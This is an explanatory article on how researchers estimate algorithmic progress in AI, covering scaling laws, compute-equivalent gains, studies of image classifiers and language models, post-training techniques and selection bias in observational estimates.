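# Algorithmic progress estimates as a measure of what AI researchers contribute beyond compute

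## Compute, training recipes and the question of who deserves the credit

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement that comes from better training methods rather than more computation. Developers use far more computation to train AI systems than they did a decade ago, and they also get more out of each unit of it. Researchers who try to separate the two effects usually estimate how much more computation the old method would need to match the new one, and they report the answer as an efficiency gain. This gain can look like a measure of what AI researchers contribute beyond the hardware.

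In a small experiment, Andrej Karpathy added modern training techniques to a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits. The error rate fell by more than half with no additional computation or data, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) recounts. In most real cases computation grows at the same time, which makes its contribution hard to separate from that of the training techniques.

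### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights or parameters. A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights start out random, so the first probabilities are useless. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the probabilities with the tokens that really came next, and computes one number for the error, the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

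new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

This procedure is called gradient descent, and one round of it is a training step. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a run usually took 250,000 steps, each covering 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Developers choose nearly everything about a model except its weights, which are learned in training. The training recipe is everything they choose about training other than the amount of computation. It includes the architecture, which is the layout of the network (the transformer, for most language models), and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. The formula above is the simplest optimizer, and most developers use elaborations of it such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. The recipe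 also includes the number of parameters and the text the model is trained on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) adds the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, and the ratio of the network's width to its depth. A new optimizer is a model-side change to the recipe, and better-filtered text is a data-side change.

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. In post-training, developers shape the model for use, for example by training it further on good answers or rewarding it for solving problems. Most of the evidence on algorithmic progress covers only pre-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) deliberately exclude better fine-tuning from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, along with prompting a model to reason in steps and adding search. The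 research institute Epoch AI considers the omission of post-training a serious gap in all the existing estimates, since it now accounts for much of the effort at leading companies. Epoch AI attributes the gap to a lack of public data on how much computation post-training uses.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

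A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model gets right. It is closer to what users care about, but equal gains in score can represent unequal amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. This is one reason to convert improvements into amounts of computation, which at least have a common unit.

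### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Counting operations instead of money excludes the effects of cheaper chips and cloud discounts, and the two measures can differ widely. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, fell 10-fold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of 184.

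For a transformer, the count follows from a short argument that Kaplan and colleagues give. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so passing text forward through N parameters costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which finds the gradient, costs about twice as much, or 4N. For D tokens of training text, total compute is then

C ≈ 6ND

The rule leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the transformer processes at once.

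More parameters and more text both lower the loss, and they do so regularly enough for a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters. The third is the penalty for training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The constants come from the fit, and here the original paper went wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the printed constants fit them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The old values still circulate, for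 instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Gopher and Chinchilla make a good test case. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into model size, and Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, reflects that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The third row below is a hypothetical model with about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla.

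| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical smaller model | 46 billion | 910 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.0943 | 0.0880 | 2.000 |

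Most of Gopher's loss penalty comes from having too little training data. Chinchilla's smaller parameter count raises its loss slightly, but its additional text lowers it by more. The two compute budgets are closer than the simple rule suggests, since Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The perplexity gap is only 7.4 against 7.2, but achieving a gap that size through compute alone would take a large increase. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and text, would lower the predicted loss only to about 1.92. Chinchilla also beat Gopher across a wide range of benchmarks.

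The two fitted exponents are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result step by step. The predicted losses are less reliable than the ratio because Gopher and Chinchilla are both far larger than the models used for the fit, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow the further one extrapolates to larger runs. The table includes a third decimal place so that readers can follow the arithmetic.

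### Effective compute

The hypothetical model in the table reaches Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute. Ho and colleagues would call its recipe two times better, and this factor of two is the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain over the old one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who switches to the new recipe and uses the same amount of training compute doubles their effective compute. Ho and colleagues' own estimate of the gain from switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's is a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the size of the model.

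Effective compute is always defined relative to a reference recipe, so any estimate has to specify what counts as merely scaling that recipe up. Hernandez and Brown allow the old recipe more compute, more parameters to go with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to describe the benefit of a better recipe, as a fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability or as a rise in the capability available for a given amount of compute. The first describes how quickly others can catch up with an existing model, and the second how far the best models can go.

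The better recipe in the Gopher example divided the same budget differently, with no new architecture. Someone had to suspect that the standard advice was wrong, and then the team had to train hundreds of models to find the right division. This raises the question of how much of the factor of two to credit to the people and how much to the compute they used in the search.

### Why people want to split the progress

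Forecasters want to separate training compute from recipes because the two grow for different reasons. Training compute grows when companies buy more chips, while recipes improve when somebody finds better ones, which AI systems could speed up. The forecasting group AI Futures uses effective compute in its model to forecast the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. METR looked for such a speed-up inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that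 METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers work only on recipes. If better recipes account for the whole acceleration, they must be improving at more than twice their old rate, and Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times. This figure depends heavily on how much recipes contributed before the acceleration. If they supplied half of the growth in effective compute (measured in logarithms, so that the two parts add up), doubling the total means that recipes now improve three times as fast, but if they supplied only a fifth, recipes now improve six times as fast.

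The split also comes up in debates that compare AI development with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain slowly, human abilities then grew rapidly, and some writers expect a similar jump in AI, which they call the "sharp left turn". Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this inference. Pope compares the search over training procedures to natural selection, and gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. In biology, the two are very unequal. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection takes one step, and without culture nearly everything the brain has learned dies with it. Pope argues that AI development is much less lopsided, because developers put their compute into one big run instead of millions of small ones that they throw away. Pope doubts that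 OpenAI spent as much compute on tuning GPT-4's recipe as on the final run. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that being able to explain one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution. The strength of the search for recipes relative to gradient descent matters to both sides, and an estimate of algorithmic progress looks like a ready-made measure of it.

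### From an efficiency gain to a claim about researchers

Using the estimate in this way takes a chain of four claims, each of which depends on the one before it.

1. **Analysts can measure efficiency gains.** This is harder than it sounds, because hardly anyone trains an old recipe at today's scale. The old recipe's side of the comparison often comes from extrapolation, and published rates of progress differ widely.
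2. **The gains make up a definite share of progress.** Compute and recipes act jointly, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the result. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if one swaps in the new inputs one at a time, each input's share depends on the order of the swaps.
3. **That share is the researchers' work.** *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and if a recipe change is worth more at larger scale, its measured gain goes up as budgets do, with no new idea from anybody. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the rest.
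4. **The share measures how much optimization the researchers performed.** Optimization power means, roughly, how strongly a process steers toward preferred outcomes, and authors define it in different ways. A lucky first guess and a search through thousands of candidates can end in the same recipe, and so in the same efficiency gain.

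## Compute-equivalent gain: measuring a recipe by running it against an older one

The most direct way to measure a compute-equivalent gain is to train models with both recipes until they perform equally well. If the old recipe needs compute C and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) describes a test of this kind, in which a small team added three now-standard components to a scaled-down GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) and measured a combined gain of about 3.5.

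### What the number depends on

The value of f depends on the target performance, the reference recipe and the compute level, so a published gain means little without all three.

Performance can mean loss, accuracy or a score on some benchmark, and a technique may improve one but not another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat a model with 20 times its training compute on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

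The choice of reference recipe matters because any change looks better against a weak one. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one reference recipe and not at all against another.

The gain can depend on the compute level, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the old recipe needs 10 units of compute to reach a modest score and the new one needs 5. For a higher score, the old recipe needs 100 units and the new one needs 10. A developer with 10 units who switches recipes can reach the modest score with half the compute, which is a gain of 2. Or the developer can use all 10 units to reach the higher score, which is a gain of 10 because the old recipe needed 100. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions of the gain equally valid. The two definitions give the same number only if the gain is the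 same at every scale, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain as a function, f(C), and any single multiplier as one point on that function. For a given old recipe, choosing a target score also determines the point, because it determines how much compute the old recipe needs.

### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's level

The 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, is the historical starting point for these measurements. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They measured it as 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. (Top-5 means that a model gets an image right if the correct label is among its five best guesses.)

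They trained AlexNet and 14 later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when each one first matched AlexNet. The later networks included versions of VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet. For one more, EfficientNet, they obtained the figures from its developers. The compute for each network is the number of operations per image, times the 1.28 million images in the training set, times the number of passes over that set. Here are seven of the sixteen:

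| Network | Year | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet needed about 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per image, which together account for the 44-fold fall in compute. ShuffleNet saved more compute on each image. VGG-11 has a gain below 1 because it took more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, even though it ended up more accurate.

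A 44-fold fall over seven years converts into a yearly factor and a halving time as follows:

yearly factor = 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.72

halving time = 7 years × ln 2 / ln 44 ≈ 1.28 years ≈ 15.4 months

Hernandez and Brown give the halving time as 16 months, which is a factor of 1.68 a year. They take Moore's law as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, which would have yielded a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

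Small decisions about training considerably change the 44-fold estimate. Under the usual training schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes, many of the networks reached the target on exactly the 31st. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network they trained except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30-fold.

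The figure also excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. It covers only the final training run, not the compute used in the automated architecture search that produced EfficientNet. It describes only one task, and Hernandez and Brown say in *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the study, that it is unclear whether the trend applies to others. They found faster gains in two games, with a factor of 8 in Go over about a year and a factor of 5 in the video game Dota 2 within a few months, but each was largely the work of a single research group over a short period.

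### Easy targets and new capabilities

By 2019, AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach, and using such an easy target can understate progress. Developers tune their networks for the best final accuracy, not for reaching a mediocre one quickly. A network built for state-of-the-art accuracy is also larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, its efficiency at that level doubled.

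The error can also go the other way. ShuffleNet v1 has about twice the gain of MobileNet v1 in the table. In the same training runs, however, MobileNet finished at 71.0% top-1 accuracy (only the best guess counts) and ShuffleNet at 64.6%. At a target of 70%, only MobileNet has a gain, because ShuffleNet never reaches that accuracy.

How much does the choice of target change the measured rate of progress? Hernandez and Brown worried about this and repeated the exercise at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, where the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before. Erdil and Besiroglu tried a wider range of targets on a larger set of published models:

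| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

These results are compatible. The halving time hardly changes across the lower targets and drops sharply only near the best accuracy anyone had reached. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean that the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 250,000 a year, which more likely shows that the measure has stopped working than that algorithms improved that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation is that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match today's best. They prefer to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, and they estimate a halving time of about nine months that way.

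In the extreme case, the same problem makes the gain infinite. If an old recipe's accuracy levels off at 70% however much compute it gets, the compute it needs grows without limit as the target rises towards 70%, and so does the new recipe's gain. Above 70%, no amount of compute is enough, so there is no C to put into the definition.

This is why a capability that nobody had before has no measurable gain over the old recipe. AlexNet was such a case, since no earlier system had matched its accuracy, and the progress it represented is not included in the factor of 44. Hernandez and Brown think that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. They guess, for example, that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody has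 run that experiment. In such cases they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, because a single ratio may be astronomically large and uninformative.

### Techniques applied after pre-training

Davidson and colleagues extended the measure to techniques that developers apply to a finished model. Their definition has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a plain model trained with compute C.
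2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute plus the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a plain model would need to reach the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers, is a typical case. On a set of mathematical word problems, it improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same number of tokens, so their compute ratio equals their parameter ratio, about 9.

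| Technique | Gain | Measured on | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20 | facts, arithmetic, dates | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 or more | many benchmarks | 10× |
| Verification: a model rates 100 solutions and submits the best | over 26 | mathematics problems | 200× |
| An agent that searches over possible actions (LATS) | over 10 | programming problems | about 80× |
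| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | a range of benchmarks | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey have gains above 5, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the usual range as 5 to 30 for an individual technique. The gain counts only training compute, so nothing in the last column of the table reduces it. With verification, the small model uses 200 times its normal compute on each answer. The large model it beats has roughly 26 times as many parameters and so needs about 26 times the small model's normal compute, which means the small model with verification uses nearly eight times as much compute per answer as the large one. If a company answers enough questions this way, the extra compute could cancel out everything it saved in training.

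Davidson and colleagues say that the individual figures are uncertain. When they re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with a different family of models, it was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave no usable figure because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. The difference from the first estimate is partly because the new benchmarks were less mathematical, and partly because the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and the technique look better.

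A very high gain can therefore mean that extra compute does little for the benchmark. One fitted curve put the gain at 1.2 million on a set of competition mathematics problems for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and chose its answers by majority vote. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted values implausible. They give no estimate for agents that browse the web or run chemistry experiments, because a plain language model cannot do those tasks with any amount of training.

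Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations shows a gain of 10 partly because the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The method also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without extending the best ones. Multiplying the gains in the table together may overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, and the component tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest the same for pre-training.

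### Early reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this change in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve from pre-training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would produce the score of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. They divided that figure by the compute used for GPT-4o, because o1 was probably GPT-4o with further training.

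On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. By comparison, the training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

Longer answers account for a good part of this. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the extra thinking. Since gains multiply, a total gain of 10 would split into two factors of about 3. The training half also includes some extra computation at answering time, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning extended thinking on multiplied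 the output by a further 10 to 20.

The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. A different bias probably makes the estimates too low. The later GPT models on the fitted curve had better pre-training recipes as well as more compute, so the curve overstates how much compute alone improved them and understates how much more a plain GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Reasoning also brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and very little on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

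A one-off gain of 10 does not measure how fast post-training improves each year. Anthropic has estimated that rate at a factor of 3, but Epoch AI points out that the company called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

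## Estimating efficiency gains from the historical record

Retraining old recipes is slow and expensive, and hardly anyone has done it for large language models. Analysts can instead use the release date, size, amount of training text and test results that developers published for each model. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, but the newer one has a lower loss. Scale cannot explain the difference, so analysts attribute it to a better recipe. Real models rarely match this closely, so analysts usually fit one formula to many models at once, with the release date as an input.

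### Adding the date to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied this method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered scores for over 400 models from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. The scores are perplexities on three standard text collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. Only 231 models had the perplexity, date, parameter count and training set size that the formula needs. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper so that a few papers do not dominate, which removed about 50 more.

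The starting point is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in which one loss penalty shrinks as the parameters N increase and another shrinks as the training tokens D increase. Ho and colleagues assume that better recipes make each parameter and each token go further, by a constant percentage a year:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(b × years)

The years run from a fixed reference date. If a is 0.1, for example, a model released ten years after that date performs as if it had 2.7 times its real number of parameters. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

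L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × years) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × years)

where α_year is a times α, and β_year is b times β. Both penalties now shrink a little every year, even if nobody adds parameters or data. Ho and colleagues dropped the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it well from their data. They report that including it does not change the halving time in practice.

Four fitted numbers determine the rate of progress. In the March 2024 version of the study they are:

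| | Exponent for scale | Coefficient for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α = 0.068 | α_year = 0.004 |
| Data | β = 0.040 | β_year = 0.036 |

Dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rate of effective parameters and of effective data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

growth of effective compute = 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 ≈ 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year

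yearly factor = e^0.96 ≈ 2.6

halving time = ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years ≈ 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues estimate a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Most later authors round this to "about 8 months" or "about 3× a year".

Because the exponent for scale is in the denominator, a fit that understates how much scale helps will overstate how fast recipes improve.

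There is only weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from using data better, which accounts for 0.90 of the 0.96 in this arithmetic. Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, one coefficient tended to be high when the other was low, and only the combined rate was stable. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

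### Ninety versions of the formula

This exact formula does not follow from theory. Progress might act only on parameters or only on data, the constants might differ between test texts, or the exponents might change over time. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the formula to all the models but one, predicts the result for the model left out, and repeats this for every model. Their preferred specification has separate constants A and B for each test text but shared exponents and a shared rate of progress. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another specification had a marginally smaller error, but it needed two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each test text.

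Specifications in which the exponents change over time explained nearly as much, between 88% and 91%. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether a new recipe saves the same percentage of compute at every scale or a larger percentage on larger runs.

Several checks left the central estimate roughly unchanged. Allowing for differences in vocabulary size gave a halving time of 8.0 months. A cruder approach measures how much less compute later models needed to match one well-known model. That gave 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, so the choice of reference model changes the answer by up to a factor of 2.5. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but other cut-off years showed little difference, and they consider the test too weak to detect a moderate speed-up.

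Ho and colleagues also estimated the value of the transformer by adding to their formula a constant that multiplies the loss for the 103 transformers in the data. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, using a transformer lowers the loss by about 5.4%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that this reduction corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or nearly two years of average progress.

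The effect of longer context is harder to separate out. Newer models take in more text at once, which makes each next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer context was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. They suggest that longer context may itself be an important part of that progress.

### How the interval widened

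The central estimate has hardly changed since March 2024, but the interval around it is now much wider. The table converts each halving time, in months, into a yearly factor using 2^(12/months).

| Version and specification | Halving time in months (interval) | Yearly factor (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| March 2024, ten best combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
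| NeurIPS, preferred | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| NeurIPS, all structures combined | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |

The March abstract gives the interval for the preferred specification, 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS abstract by Ho and colleagues gives 2 to 22 months, close to the spread across all the specifications. Converted to yearly factors, 2 to 22 months is 1.5× to 64×, the range in Ho's 2026 table for Epoch AI, though the abstract calls it a 90% interval and the table calls it 95%. Ho attributes the widening to updated data. He also mentions that an outside economist, Parker Whitfill, found a bug in the code that did not change the numbers much.

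Updated data cannot be the whole explanation, because the combined estimate already had a very wide interval in March 2024. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which formula is right, which the interval for a single formula leaves out. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end of the combined estimate. At 64× a year, a training run would need less than 1/4,000 of its original compute after two years.

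Compounded from 2014 to 2023, even the central rate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the data set shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that this is partly because early researchers rarely trained language models with very large amounts of compute, so the old high-compute models needed for such a comparison do not exist.

### The earlier study of image classifiers

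Ho and colleagues took their approach from Erdil and Besiroglu, who had used it in 2022 on image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so Erdil and Besiroglu used S-shaped curves instead of the loss penalties:

accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each factor rises from 0 to 1, and because they are multiplied together, abundant compute cannot make up for a severe shortage of images. The formula expresses effective compute on a logarithmic scale, as a constant plus 0.159 for every year since 2012 plus 0.154 times the logarithm of training compute. One year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Across resampled data, the average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2.5×, with a range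 of 1.4× to 8×.

The separate yearly coefficient for effective data is only 0.019 and does not differ significantly from zero. Newer classifiers mostly needed less computation to reach a given accuracy, with little sign that they needed fewer images. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that compute savings make up more than 75% of algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' fit for language models, nearly all the progress is in the data term, but this does not necessarily contradict the vision result because the two studies divide progress differently. The vision study separates compute from data, while the language study separates parameters from data, and training compute depends on both parameters and data.

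Erdil and Besiroglu excluded models that came from automated architecture search. They also excluded later re-implementations of old models, because modern software might have improved them. They had too few models from the early years to estimate a separate rate of progress for each year, so they assumed a constant rate. Their study is therefore not evidence that progress was steady.

### Laboratories that know how good their recipes are

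The formulas above assume that recipe quality depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good recipes in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result because recipe quality differs between laboratories, and each laboratory learns something about its own recipes from small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the large training run.

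A made-up example shows how the bias arises. In the same year, one laboratory with an excellent recipe trains on 1 trillion tokens, and another with a poor recipe trains on 10 trillion to keep up. Both reach the same loss. An analyst who sees only the dates, token counts and losses would conclude that ten times as much data makes no difference, and so would fit too small an exponent for data. Because data sets also grew over the years, the analyst would then attribute the improvement from larger data sets to the passage of time and overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

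The bias can also go the other way. If the laboratories with the best recipes also have the largest data sets, the analyst attributes all of their reduction in loss to data, and so overestimates the exponent and underestimates the rate of progress. Whitfill finds both directions plausible. A company that is already ahead may see no reason to spend more on data, but a company with a strong engineering team may be good at both recipes and data collection.

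For the algebra, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law to a single input, data:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × years − βε

Here ε is how much better or worse a laboratory's recipe is than the norm for its year. No data set includes it, so analysts fit the equation without it. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the estimated rate β_year/β is too low if ε and ln D are positively correlated, and too high if they are negatively correlated.

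To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dates and data-set sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact size of the bias too seriously, because it depends on an assumption about how much laboratories differ.

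The real data contain one hint about the direction. Experiments that keep the recipe fixed and vary the amount of data cannot suffer from this bias, and they put the exponent for data at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the true exponent is nine times larger and β_year stays the same, the growth rate is nine times smaller. This does not mean dividing 3× by nine, because the growth rate is a logarithm:

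ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per year

1.10 / 9 ≈ 0.122 per year

e^0.122 ≈ 1.13

Progress of 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×, and the halving time would lengthen from under 8 months to nearly 6 years. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggest that it comes from the range of models they used. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of this range, curves with very different exponents have similar slopes. The formulas also differ, since Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes the irreducible loss and Ho and colleagues' preferred fit does not. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because they found very similar exponents when they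 included it.

Whitfill's algebra also shows that, for selection to explain the whole gap, laboratories with ten times the usual amount of data for their year would have to use it about eight times less efficiently than their competitors. A difference that large is needed to shrink the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 in the simplified equation. Some laboratories probably do make up for poor training recipes with more data, but so strong a pattern across the field seems unlikely. A weaker form of the objection is harder to dismiss, because even a moderate correlation between data and efficiency would shift the rate considerably, and nobody knows whether that correlation is positive or negative.

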